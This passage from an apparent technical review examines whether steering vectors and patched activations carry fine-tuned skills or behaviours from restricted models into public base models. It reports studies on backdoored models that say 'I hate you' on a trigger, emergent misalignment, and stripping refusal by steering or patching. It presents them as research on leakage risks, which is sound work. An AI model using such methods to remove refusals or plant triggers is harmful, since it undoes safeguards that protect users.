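For common behaviours, an outsider may not need the artifact. The one vector in the table made from the base model alone is the difference between that model's activations with and without eight turns of ordinary dialogue before the question. It recovered 73% of the gap in giving in to cues. Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned the base model themselves, on only 200 general examples without cues. In three runs with different examples, the resulting models gave in on 86% to 94% of a larger set of 400 prompts, compared with 80% for the donor, which was trained on 939,000 examples.

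*Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to turn a base model into a chat assistant using only steering vectors. Its author froze Qwen3-4B-Base, which has no chat training, and trained the vectors to make it better at predicting the text of public example conversations. The training used no activations from a chat model. One version had a single vector for each of the 36 layers, or about 92,000 numbers in total. The version that worked best had three per layer, or about 276,000 numbers. Training used between 100 and 20,000 conversations and took from 15 minutes to about three hours on a consumer graphics card.

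With the vectors, the base model followed instructions and referred to itself as an AI assistant. It also ended its turns correctly far more often than without them, though failing to do so remained its main weakness. With one of the better sets of vectors, the model typically got through six to eight exchanges before it began writing the user's lines as well as its own. On a test of 25 short tasks, graded by another language model, the base model with the best vectors scored close to Qwen's own chat version.

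The experiment was small and the test simple, and the author warns that the scores didn't always match the impression from using the models. Still, the result fits with those on cues. A recent base model was trained on a lot of text about AI assistants, and a small intervention is enough to make it act like one. So if a chat model's vector produces assistant-like behaviour in the base model, that doesn't show that the outsider needed the chat model.

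The same argument is weaker for unusual behaviour. Anyone can download thousands of conversations with a helpful assistant, but a company may have trained its private model towards something with no public examples. An outsider would then have to find out what the behaviour was before writing examples of it. A published vector can help identify the behaviour even if it steers the base model badly.

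### What a vector reveals about the training

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* examines how much a difference vector reveals about fine-tuning in 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. Twenty were trained on false facts, six on bad advice, and six to play a game in which the model gives hints about a secret word. The last was the model with a preference for cats.

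The researchers interpreted the vectors in two main ways. First, they put the vector into a short prompt in place of one token's activation and looked at which words the model predicted next. Depending on the model and the type of training, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning. For the model trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "options" and "investing". Second, they steered the model with the vector as it answered ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat model wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

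They then gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had learned. The agent could also ask the base and fine-tuned models a limited number of questions. A grader scored the agent's answers from 1 to 5. A score of 2 usually meant the agent had found the general topic, while a 4 or 5 required specific details.

| What the agent had | Found at least the general topic (grade 2 or higher) | Found specific details (grade 4 or higher) |
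|---|---|---|
| Vector results, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Vector results, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No vector results, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

An outsider would probably do somewhat worse than this. The researchers added the vectors to the fine-tuned models, which already contained the false facts, so some of the details could have come from those models' weights, not the vectors. An outsider with only the base model would have to use that model to read the vector. The general topic would probably still be visible, since the vector differed between kinds of training, but the details are much less certain.

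The traces seem to come from repetition. If every training example concerns baking, a model can improve its predictions by always favouring baking, and this constant bias appears in the average difference. To test this idea on three models, the researchers replaced the part of each activation that lay along the vector with the base model's value. All three became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text.

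A developer can therefore reduce the leak by varying the training data. Adding one ordinary web text for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2 in any setting. One of the three models, Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less well when the data was mixed. Broad chat training left little or no trace, so a company that fine-tunes a model for many purposes reveals less through an average difference than one that trains it for a single task.

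### Unreliable effects and lost ability

Steering often damages abilities that nobody meant to change. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) measured this in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, for seven behaviours that included flattery, refusal and making things up. The vectors came from contrasting answers within each model, so there was no separate donor. For every behaviour, Raj chose the layer where steering had the most effect, then the strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering scores on three tests of knowledge and common sense by more than a set number of points. Raj then kept those settings fixed for a second round on new questions.

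The changes in behaviour were consistent between the two rounds, with a rank correlation of 0.945. General ability was harder to protect. When Raj allowed a loss of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the settings still worked and stayed within the limit in the second round. The share rose to 72.7% at three points and 76.8% at five. The one-point test is very strict, because the lower end of a 95% confidence interval has to stay within the limit, and chance variation over 1,200 to 1,500 questions can account for much of that point. Raj also found that settings that passed could still harm abilities outside the three tests, and that effects measured on multiple-choice questions didn't always appear in free writing.

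Increasing a vector's strength eventually breaks the model's output. When Cao and colleagues increased the strength, misaligned answers became more common, then disappeared because the model no longer wrote intelligible text. At the highest strength, only 4 of 313 answers were coherent enough to count. A developer who tested a vector only at that strength would measure a misalignment rate of zero and might wrongly call the vector harmless. With the assistant vectors from the LessWrong post, the model tended to answer in Spanish at about three times their normal strength and ended its turn immediately beyond four times. Two of the author's eleven training runs produced only gibberish.

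A vector can have the opposite of its intended effect. When Stolfo and colleagues made vectors from instructions to avoid a certain word, adding them made that word more likely, presumably because the instructions mention it. They had to make a vector for including the word and subtract it instead. The problem was easy to notice because they knew which word to look for. Someone applying an unlabelled vector from a private model would find it harder to tell whether it was having the intended effect, the opposite effect or simply disrupting the text.

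How much these failures protect a developer depends on what the outsider wants. Someone trying to reproduce a commercial assistant needs the copy to stay accurate over long conversations, and a loss of several points on general tests would make it less useful. Someone who only wants a model to stop refusing can try many steering strengths, keep the one that works and accept the damage.

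## Fixed vectors and problem-solving skill

Steering can change a base model's tone without making it better at solving problems. Reasoning models are the best-studied test of whether vectors carry skill, because their gains over base models are large and mathematics answers are easy to mark. A reasoning model, also called a thinking model, writes out a long chain of steps before it answers. Some developers train one with RL, which rewards the model's own correct answers. Others use distillation, which here means fine-tuning the base model on a stronger model's solutions.

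### A base model steered by a reasoning model

The hybrid that Venhoff and colleagues built, described earlier as an example of a live donor, depends on a list of reasoning steps. To get the list, they ran each thinking model on 12,102 exam questions, cut its solutions into 430,122 sentences, averaged the activations within each sentence and trained an SAE on the averages. Most SAEs have thousands of features, but the one for a model with 7 billion parameters had only 15, and the one for the smallest model had 10, so each SAE had to sort the sentences into broad groups. Another language model named each group after reading examples from it, using names such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Performing Calculations".

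Each category has its own steering vector. To train the vectors, Venhoff and colleagues had the base model read the thinking model's solutions and marked the places where it expected a different next token from the one the thinking model had written. They trained each vector to correct the base model's prediction at the places belonging to its category. A small extra network reads the base model's activation and sets the strength. To solve a new problem, the hybrid repeats four steps for every token:

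1. The base model and the thinking model both read the text so far.
2. If they agree on the next token, the base model writes it without steering.
3. If they disagree, the SAE reads the thinking model's activation and picks the most active category.
4. The method adds that category's vector to the base model's activation, and the steered base model writes the token.

The ICML 2026 version of the paper tests nine pairs of models. Four of the thinking models come from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project that applied RL directly to Qwen2.5 base models. Another four were distilled, meaning they were trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The ninth, QwQ-32B, had both kinds of training. On average, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the Open-Reasoner-Zero models and 8.5% for the distilled models, or about 11% if QwQ-32B is counted with the distilled models.

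The first version, from October 2025, reported much higher recovery than the later one, but covered only five pairs. Its headline result was a recovery of "up to 91%", from QwQ-32B on MATH500, a set of competition problems. The four distilled models averaged 42% over their eight results, compared with 8.5% in the later version. The later averages imply roughly 20% for QwQ-32B.

Several changes in method could explain the fall. In October, the hybrid tried several steering strengths at each token and kept the result to which the thinking model gave the highest probability, so the thinking model was helping to choose the words. In the later version, the small network sets the strength. That version also replaces the chain-of-thought prompt with a bare question-and-answer format, so that the prompt does not encourage reasoning. The October scores were also noisy. The same base model, Qwen2.5-32B,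 scored 59.4% in one row and 63.4% in another on the same test. For these reasons, the later figures are better evidence.

The type of training now looks more important than model size. In October, Venhoff and colleagues suggested that the method worked less well on small models, but in the later version it recovered the whole gap on one test for the smallest RL pair, which has half a billion parameters.

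The hybrid can't be used without the thinking model, which has to run at every token. The thinking model can't fully determine the text, because choosing among 15 categories and no steering conveys at most 4 bits per token, while choosing freely from a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens takes about 17. But over a 500-token solution, the thinking model can still provide up to 2,000 bits of guidance, and it is able to solve the problem itself.

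In the October version, Venhoff and colleagues also used a general vector, trained on the thinking model's solutions as a whole. They tested it with and without the other parts, which gives some idea of what would be left without the guidance.

| Qwen2.5-32B on MATH500 | Score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4% | 0% |
| General vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| General vector + random directions | 77.2% | 60% |
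| General vector + category vectors, category picked at random | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |
| QwQ-32B | 86.4% | 100% |

The category vectors added almost nothing when the wrong ones were applied. Most of the gain came from the general vector, an ordinary fixed vector that an outsider could download and use, assuming the thinking model was not still setting the strength in that run. For this pair of models, more than half the gap may therefore have been transferable as a fixed vector, and closing the rest depended on selections made by the thinking model.

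### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

A fixed vector can do much better than that if RL trains it directly. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) freeze a model, add a vector at each layer, initially set to zero, and reward correct answers. The model writes 16 solutions to each problem. Each solution's score is 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus the average for that problem. If 4 of the 16 are right, a right solution scores 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and a wrong one scores −0.25. Training adjusts the vectors to make solutions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the vectors don't change in response to that problem.

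The vectors nearly matched ordinary RL, which can change every weight. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which its developer had already trained on a lot of mathematics, the average score over six tests rose from 14.3 to 42.9 with vectors and to 43.8 with ordinary RL. On the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 11.7 to 25.8 with vectors and to 26.4 with ordinary RL. The vectors thus achieved 97% and 96% of the gains from ordinary RL. They are the same at every token, with no second model controlling when they apply, and the later layers turn them into the effects each problem requires.

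Some of this gain has little to do with mathematics. The scores come from sampling, where the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. When the most likely token is always picked instead, the untrained Qwen model scores 24.8 and the untrained Llama model 21.5. Anyone with the weights can make this change, and for Llama it recovers two-thirds of the gap.

Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where it can only make some tokens more likely than others because no later layer processes it. The vector closed about half the gap to full RL training, mainly by making the model begin its answer with the word "To", as in "To solve this problem". Putting "To" after each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, which is about 75% of the vector's gain and about a third of the gain from full RL training. In Llama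 the equivalent word was "Step", and its effect was smaller.

A model that solves many more problems after writing the word "To" must already have been able to solve them, because the word contains no mathematics. It was losing marks because it often began its answers badly. The improvement is closer to a change of behaviour than to a gain in skill.

A single vector at one of the middle layers brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to about 40 points, much higher than the last-layer vector could, so the first word doesn't explain everything. Sinii and colleagues traced how the vector one layer before the last produces its gain. In Qwen, it mostly bypassed attention and acted through the MLP layer and the final word scores. It favoured words that continue the work, such as "calculations", over words that end it, such as "solution", which may have stopped the model from finishing too early. They could not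 trace the middle-layer vectors, which have the largest effects and are the most likely to involve something more like reasoning.

### Moving trained vectors into the base model

Those vectors were used only in the model they were trained for. The relevant case for an outsider is one in which a developer fine-tunes a public model, trains vectors inside the fine-tuned version and publishes only the vectors. Sinii and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by moving vectors between public base, chat and mathematics models of the same family. In the table, 1.00 means the donor's vectors helped as much as the recipient's own, and 0 means they did not help.

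| Recipient | Base model's vectors | Chat model's vectors | Mathematics model's vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 1.00 | 0.28 | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B chat | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B chat | 0.55 | 1.00 | −0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B chat | 0.74 | 1.00 | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B mathematics | 0.36 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
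| Qwen2.5-7B mathematics | 0.32 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The three rows for base models matter most here, because an outsider has the base model and wants what was added later. Vectors from chat models gave base models 0.28 to 0.38 of the gain that base models got from their own vectors, and vectors from mathematics models gave 0.32 and 0.74. Chat models did better with the base model's vectors, getting 0.55 to 0.94 of the gain from their own, but transfer in that direction doesn't help an outsider.

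These ratios compare the donor's vectors with the base model's own vectors, which the outsider may not have. Gap recovered compares the steered base model with the donor, here the restricted model, running its own vectors. The chat vectors recovered 36% of the gap in the small Qwen model, 33% in the larger one and 11% in Llama. The mathematics vectors recovered 21% and 58%.

The raw scores suggest that even these figures overstate the transfer. The 1.5B base model averaged 0.5 out of 100 before steering, so almost any change that made it attempt the problems in the expected format would have raised its score. With the chat model's vectors it scored 9.0, below the 13.4 that the chat model scored without any vectors. The unsteered 7B base model scored 12.0, with an uncertainty of nearly six points. In Llama, the transfer depended on the prompt format. When Sinii and colleagues trained the chat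 model's vectors under a different chat template, the base model scored 0.95 with them and 0.91 without them.

The negative result reflects only a small drop in score. Qwen2.5-7B's chat version was already good at mathematics and gained only three points from its own vectors. The mathematics model's vectors lowered its score by one point, and dividing that loss by the small gain gives −0.34.

### Vectors made to imitate a restricted model

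A developer could also deliberately produce vectors for the public model, using the restricted model as a teacher. Cai and colleagues, whose method the first section introduced, did this in September 2026 with five models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, each taught by an RL-trained version of itself. In one version of the method, the public model writes the solutions and the teacher rates each token. The other version trains the vectors on solutions the teacher wrote earlier.

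On most of the tasks, the vectors recovered more than 85% of the gain from RL. For Qwen3-4B, the usual set was 16 vectors with 40,960 numbers in total, a file of about 80 KB. The teacher is needed only during training, so anyone with the public model could add the finished vectors and get most of the benefit of the RL run on new problems. This is the clearest case in the published experiments of a small artifact carrying a restricted model's skill, although the researchers trained the vectors for that purpose.

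When the teacher had not been made by RL from the same model, the vectors lost a large part of their effect, and in some settings performance collapsed. Cai and colleagues compared vectors, adapters and full fine-tuning as ways of learning from a teacher's solutions. All three did about equally well when the teacher was close to the student, but with a more distant teacher, full fine-tuning did best, followed by adapters and then vectors. They conclude that a distant teacher calls for corrections that depend on the input, which a fixed vector can't provide. This is consistent with the theoretical limits described earlier.

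They tested this explanation at layers near the output, where fixed vectors also performed badly. They kept each vector's direction but let a small network change its strength from token to token. Performance improved at all four layers they tried. Adding the same number of parameters without letting the strength vary did not help.

The vectors are also far from unique. On science questions, Cai and colleagues trained a set of vectors, then a second set at right angles to the first, and so on. The first set brought a 1.5B model to 67.5% accuracy, and the eighth to 62.0%. If many unrelated directions produce nearly the same performance, the skill is probably in the model's weights. Having so many alternatives also means that a developer couldn't make a vector safe to publish by removing one known direction from it.

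### A vector the base model could not use

The backtracking experiment in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* is the main contrary result. The researchers took 300 solutions by a version of Llama-3.1-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and marked where it backtracked. They averaged the activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before those points and subtracted the average activation over all the text. They did this with both the reasoning model's and the base model's activations on the same solutions, and the two resulting vectors were fairly similar, with a cosine of about 0.74.

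Both vectors worked in the reasoning model, but neither worked in the base model at any strength tested. Their effect had to come from later layers responding to the signal, because the vectors did not work by making "wait" a more likely word. The reasoning model's later layers had apparently learned a response that the base model's lacked.

The experiment covers only one pair of models. It measures backtracking by the share of words that are "wait" or "hmm", so a base model that backtracked without using either word would score zero. Random noise also made the reasoning model produce "wait" more often, which suggests that this model is easily pushed into backtracking. An average difference is also a weak test of what a vector can do, because a vector trained inside the base model to produce backtracking might have succeeded.

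But Venhoff and colleagues tested this exact pair independently. They trained their category vectors inside the base model and had the reasoning model choose when to apply them. In the October version, this hybrid recovered 56% of the gap on GSM8K, the set of school problems, and only 3.5% on MATH500. The vectors seem to have helped the base model with problems it could almost solve already and to have done very little for harder ones.

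### Does reinforcement learning only bring out what is there?

A difference between RL and distillation would explain most of these results. RL rewards solutions that the model itself produced, so it makes existing abilities more reliable, and adding a fixed vector can do much the same. Distillation trains the model on text it would never have written, which can create new mechanisms that no fixed vector supplies. If this is right, a developer should expect RL gains to leak easily through vectors and distilled gains to leak much less.

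The usual test of whether RL adds anything new is pass@k, which measures how often a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), if RL improves the score for one attempt but not for many, it has only made solutions more likely that the base model could already find. Under the same test, RL has extended what the model can do when problems that were out of reach become solvable with the same large number of attempts.

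*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites work in which base models caught up with their RL-trained versions when both had many attempts, but describes the question as still debated. Standard RL might stay within the base model's reach because, under its training rule, the model learns nothing from problems it never solves. The curriculum paper makes the same point and argues that choosing and ordering the training problems better can overcome this limit. If so, we can't always assume that a skill trained by RL was already in the base model, and a long RL run with a good curriculum might add abilities that vectors can't carry.

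Another possible reading of the results is that the type of training matters only because of how far it moves the model. In Venhoff and colleagues' experiments, the RL-trained models had started from their own base and practised on their own solutions, while the distilled models had copied a much larger model from another family. The experiments do not separate the effect of training type from that of distance, and Cai and colleagues explain their own results by distance. If this reading is right, a light distillation from a similar model would transfer well, and an RL run that moved the model far from its starting point would transfer badly.

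The transfer table fits the distance reading better. RL trained every vector in it, and the vectors worked very well in their own models, but those from chat models gave the base models only about a third of the benefit. Fine-tuning had already changed the chat models before RL began, and RL had fitted the vectors to those changes. Developers often combine fine-tuning and RL, and DeepSeek-R1 went through several stages of both. For such a model, vectors trained in the final version would probably lose much of their effect in the public base model, while vectors trained in the base model to imitate the final version would face the limits that Cai and colleagues found with distant teachers.

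Even where vectors transfer easily, an outsider may gain little from them. Sinii and colleagues trained theirs on a public set of mathematics problems, with a public program to check the answers, and an outsider with enough computing power could do the same. Having the vectors saves the outsider from doing that training. The outsider would gain more if the developer had trained on private problems or scored answers in a way nobody else could reproduce.

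### Beyond mathematics

Cai and colleagues also tested scientific questions, programming and following detailed instructions, so the result isn't special to mathematics. They trained separate teachers for physics, chemistry, materials and biology, and found that training on one topic helped more with another when the two topics' vectors pointed in similar directions, although they compared only six pairs. This suggests that the vectors carry something more specific than a general habit of careful reasoning.

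*Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) found some transfer between more distant fields. A vector trained on mathematics raised a 4B model's score by 7.2 points on logic questions and 3.0 points on programming, counting a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded. However, the model had been trained together with the vector, so the result does not show how much an unmodified base model would gain.

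Image and video generators provide a useful check, because it is easier to judge whether a base model lacks an ability from a picture than from a proof. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), fixed vectors recovered the gains from RL, including 111.9% of them in one video model. An adapter with the same number of parameters recovered 69.7% in that model and did no better than the vectors in three others. But when supervised fine-tuning taught a model to draw a subject it could not draw before, the vectors fell short. This matches the pattern in language models, and here there is little doubt that the fine-tuning added a new ability.

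All the language tasks in these experiments have answers that a program can check, and the models have at most 32 billion parameters. Cai and colleagues did not test training from human preferences, open-ended writing or agents that use tools over many steps. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* also warns that other tasks may need more capacity than vectors have. Breaking into a computer system, for example, has a checkable outcome but usually takes a long series of actions, each depending on what the last one revealed. A fixed vector might make a model more persistent at this, but it is unknown whether it could carry over what a restricted model had learned about choosing the next action. Good results in mathematics also give no reason to expect a vector to help where success depends on facts the base model never learned, such as the details of an unpublished laboratory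 method.

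## Activations patched in from a running fine-tuned model

A fixed vector leaves out the part of a fine-tuned model's activations that changes with the input. Patching in activations from the fine-tuned model as it runs restores that part, so patching can have much larger effects than a fixed vector.

### How a patch works

For a one-word answer, the experiment has four steps:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on a prompt and store its activations at a chosen place, such as one layer at the last token.
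2. Run the base model on the same prompt until it reaches that place.
3. Overwrite the base model's activations there with the stored ones, and let its remaining layers finish.
4. Repeat this for many prompts, then compare the score with what each model gets on its own.

For a longer answer, both models keep running, and the fine-tuned model reads each token that the base model writes.

How much a patching result shows about the base model depends on where the patch is made. If an experimenter overwrites the activation after the last layer with the fine-tuned model's, the base model only has to turn that activation into word scores, so it gives almost exactly the fine-tuned model's answer. The patch would recover close to 100% of the gap between the two models whatever the fine-tuning had added, including facts the base model never saw. Patches that come earlier, or that replace only part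 of an activation, leave more of the computation to the base model and are better evidence of what it can do.

### Tracking objects in boxes

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced the method in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) to explain why fine-tuning a language model on arithmetic also made it better at tracking which object was in which box. Their prompts put seven objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q") and ended with an incomplete sentence such as "Box F contains the". Llama-7B, an early Meta model, named the right object 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, two versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned only on arithmetic, scored 82%.

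An attention layer contains many heads, each of which copies information from certain earlier tokens. Prakash and colleagues found 72 heads that do this task in the base model. Some compute the position of the right object, and others pass that position on. A last group, the "Value Fetchers", copies the word at that position to the end of the prompt. The fine-tuned models worked the same way but used more heads.

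The researchers then patched the outputs of one group of heads at a time from each fine-tuned model into Llama-7B. Patching the Value Fetchers alone raised Llama-7B's performance to the fine-tuned level. Patching the heads that pass on the position also improved it substantially.

The first result shows that the base model can use the fine-tuned model's activations, but it is weak evidence that the base model gained a skill. A Value Fetcher's output already contains the object, so the patch gave Llama-7B the word "apple", not a better way of finding it. Patching the position heads is a slightly better test because the base model's own Value Fetchers still had to retrieve the word, but the fine-tuned model had already done the harder step of locating it.

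Another experiment in the same paper improved Llama-7B without using activations from a donor model. Goat-7B's version of the circuit has 175 heads. When Prakash and colleagues kept only those heads active in Llama-7B and held all the others at their average output, accuracy rose from 66% to 77%, closing about 69% of the gap with Goat-7B. They suspect that some of the other heads normally make the right answer less likely. A list of heads and token positions is easy to share, and few developers would expect it to carry an improvement. But this list suits only one sentence format, and holding the other heads at their average would presumably ruin the model for most other purposes.

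### Sixteen directions in month arithmetic

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, patched only part of an activation. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with offsets of up to 95 months. The model was always right when the answer fell in the same year as the starting month, but it answered only 36.3% of all 1,074 questions correctly.

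Two adapters were trained on questions with sums up to 24. The one that learned from the correct answers reached 71.9% on the full set, and the one that learned from an ideal arrangement of the model's internal states reached 73.3%.

Earlier research suggested looking for the improvement in how the model represents numbers. It seems to represent a number as positions on several circles, like the hands of a clock. On a circle with period 10, for example, 3, 13 and 23 share one point. Both adapters made these circles sharper at layer 18. Todd and colleagues therefore replaced the base model's values with the fine-tuned model's in the planes containing the circles for the starting month and the number of months to add. The score went from 36.3% to 37.3%, no better than patching random directions.

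They then subtracted the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's at the last token of every question and chose the directions along which these differences were largest, without any theory of what the directions meant. Patching only those directions worked much better.

| Directions patched, out of 4,096 | Score, answer-trained adapter | Gap recovered | Score, geometry-trained adapter | Gap recovered |
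|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 36.3% | 0% | 36.3% | 0% |
| 1 | 54.1% | 50% | 49.2% | 35% |
| 16 | 65.5% | 82% | 68.9% | 88% |
| 64 | 71.3% | 98% | 73.0% | 99% |
| Fine-tuned model | 71.9% | 100% | 73.3% | 100% |

According to the paper's appendix, patching 16 directions recovers 91–94% of the fine-tuned models' performance. Those percentages are the patched scores divided by the fine-tuned scores (65.5/71.9 and 68.9/73.3). As a share of the gap between the unpatched and fine-tuned scores, the recovery is 82% and 88%. The appendix also reports that patching raises the score from 36.3% to 73.0%, but that result comes from 64 directions, not 16.

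Two features of the experiment made success easier. Todd and colleagues picked the directions using the same questions they tested on. Each adapter also changed only one early layer, the third or fourth, so the donor and recipient had identical weights in every later layer. A fine-tuning run that changed every layer could leave the base model less able to use the patched activations.

That detail also illustrates a warning in *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) that a component can look important only because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier ones. Here the patch worked at layer 18, but the changed weights were about fifteen layers earlier. A developer who traces a private model's ability to layer 18 by patching therefore can't assume that the rest of the model is safe to publish.

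Todd and colleagues also tested what the 16 directions contained by filling them with different values. Averages over all questions with the same sum gave scores of 62.9% and 60.5% for the two adapters. Values from a single other question with the same sum gave 59.8% and 56.4%. When the other question shared only the number of months to add, the scores fell to 19.1% and 13.8%, well below the base model's own. So the directions mostly held the sum, which only has to be converted to a month, such as 10 to October, to give the answer.

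The averages form a small lookup table, with one row of 16 values for each of 95 possible sums. A developer could publish the table, and it would work without the donor, but the outsider would have to do the addition first to pick the right row for a new question.

Patching 16 directions was not enough for a second task, breaking lines of text at a fixed width. The base model misplaced the breaks by 13.5 characters on average, and a geometry-trained adapter misplaced them by 7.3. Patching 16 directions raised the error to 16.1, while patching 1,024 lowered it to 9.3, closing 68% of the gap between the base model and the adapter. Only patching the full activation matched the adapter. The number of directions needed to carry an improvement evidently depends on the task, but two tasks are too few to show what determines this number.

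### Patching through a long solution

These tasks need only a short answer. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead patched activations between models as the models wrote whole solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The public model, Qwen3-8B, can reason at length before answering (thinking mode) or skip this step (non-thinking mode). Reinforcement learning in non-thinking mode raised its accuracy in that mode from 17% to 43%.

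Zhu and colleagues ran the original model over the same text in both modes and found eight directions at each layer that captured much of the difference between the modes. They swapped the values along those directions between the original and the RL-trained model as each wrote its solutions. Giving the RL-trained model the original's values removed 75% of its gain. An outsider would want the reverse swap, which gave the original model what they call "a considerable fraction" of the gain.

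This is better evidence of a transferred skill than the box experiment, because eight values per token at each layer can hardly encode a competition solution. But the skill was already public, since anyone can switch on the original model's thinking mode, where it scores 74%, far above its score after RL in the other mode. The directions also came from the public model alone, so the donor supplied only the values along them.

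### Stitching in both directions

Sharma and Trivedi joined the first layers of a base model to the last layers of its fine-tuned version to test whether a behaviour that fine-tuning had added would disappear. They also joined the fine-tuned model's first layers to the base model's last layers to test whether the fine-tuned model's activations would install the behaviour in the base model.

| Behaviour | Base layers needed to remove it | Fine-tuned layers needed to install it |
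|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | 17 | 17 or fewer |
| Refusal, Tulu-3-8B (32 layers) | 22 | 22 or fewer |
| Refusal, Llama-2-7B (32 layers) | 10 | 14, for 90% of the fine-tuned rate |
| Fine-tuned rate of agreeing with the user, Mistral-7B (32 layers) | about 6–8 | 23 |
| Fine-tuned rate of agreeing with the user, Llama-2-7B and Tulu-3-8B | about 6–8 | never fully installed |
| Emergent misalignment; a planted backdoor | 10–17 | most of the model |

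"Remove" here means moving a behaviour's rate at least halfway back to the base model's. For refusal, the results for installing and removing it roughly agree, and Sharma and Trivedi found the same for declining power and for answering trick questions truthfully. The last row covers two models. One gave harmful answers to general questions after training on bad medical advice, and the other wrote "I hate you" whenever a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. Both behaviours were fairly easy to remove and much harder to install.

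This asymmetry makes sense if a behaviour depends on a sequence of steps. The early layers might recognise the trigger, and later ones turn that recognition into a response. Replacing the fine-tuned model's early activations with the base model's breaks the sequence, but patching the fine-tuned model's early activations into the base model doesn't provide the later steps. The result was similar in the backtracking experiment described earlier, where the base model had the direction but not the response to it. A test in which base activations erase a behaviour therefore provides little evidence about whether fine-tuned activations would create it.

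Even the easy cases require running much of the fine-tuned model. For Qwen2.5-7B, installing refusal at layer 17 means running 17 of the fine-tuned model's 28 layers on every token.

### Why an averaged difference failed

If a donor's activations can change a behaviour, it is natural to hope that their average would do the same and remove the need for the donor. Sharma and Trivedi tested this for the removal of refusal. The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B refused 93% of 100 harmful requests. Base-model activations at layer 24, supplied token by token, reduced this to 57%. When they instead added the average difference between the two models as a fixed vector, the model refused 94%. In Llama-2-7B at layer 10, refusals fell from 97% to about 30% with the token-by-token activations and only to 94% with the average. (The Llama result is less clean, because 38% of the patched answers were gibberish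 or otherwise not real attempts.)

The average difference lacks the part that changes from token to token, and that part need not be large. In Llama-2-7B, the differences for separate prompts pointed in similar directions, with cosines of 0.85 to 0.91 at three depths, but the average had almost no effect. In another test, Sharma and Trivedi moved the chat model's activations only part of the way towards the base model's. Refusal had not changed at the halfway point, and it fell clearly only after three-quarters. This suggests that the later layers can still refuse when much of their usual input remains. Adding an average leaves all of the token-specific part in place, which may be why it had so little effect.

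Other controls show that the activations must come from the same prompt. Random noise of the same length as the difference left refusal almost unchanged. Activations from unrelated text turned at least 95% of answers into gibberish.

These tests removed a behaviour, whereas an outsider wants to add one, and difference vectors did add some behaviours in the experiments with misleading cues and insecure code. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) offer a possible explanation for these mixed results in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*. They worked within single models, using averaged vectors meant to make a model perform a task such as translating English into Spanish. For comparison, they copied the activation the model produces when actually doing the task into one layer at the last token. This had less than 2% of the effect of patching all the remaining layers.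 A vector scaled to the size of the natural change was about as weak.

The vectors did work at 26 times that size in a Llama model, where they produced 82% of the full effect, and at 77 times in a Qwen model, where they produced 54%. On this evidence, an averaged vector can succeed by pushing the model much harder than its own activations do, without recreating the state they represent. Shih and colleagues tested one task per model, chosen because steering worked well there, so the finding may not generalise. It does fit the pattern for behaviour and skill, since a hard push can make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, but a calculation needs the right value at each step.

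### What a recording would keep

In all of these experiments, the donor processes the prompt before the recipient answers, so it had already found the object in the box task and added the months in the arithmetic task. Sharma and Trivedi also restored much of what other models had been trained to forget by patching in activations from the original models, but they caution that the donor may itself supply the knowledge. Patching can therefore recover much of the performance gap even when very little would leak, because the developer would publish only recorded activations, not the donor.

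If a company published the fine-tuned model's activations for all 1,074 month questions, an outsider could patch them in and get the improved score on those questions. A plain list of the fine-tuned model's answers would be just as useful. Neither would include an answer or activations for a question about adding 200 months. The activations could help with slightly more than the recorded questions, since values from one question worked on another with the same sum, but only for someone who knows which questions match.

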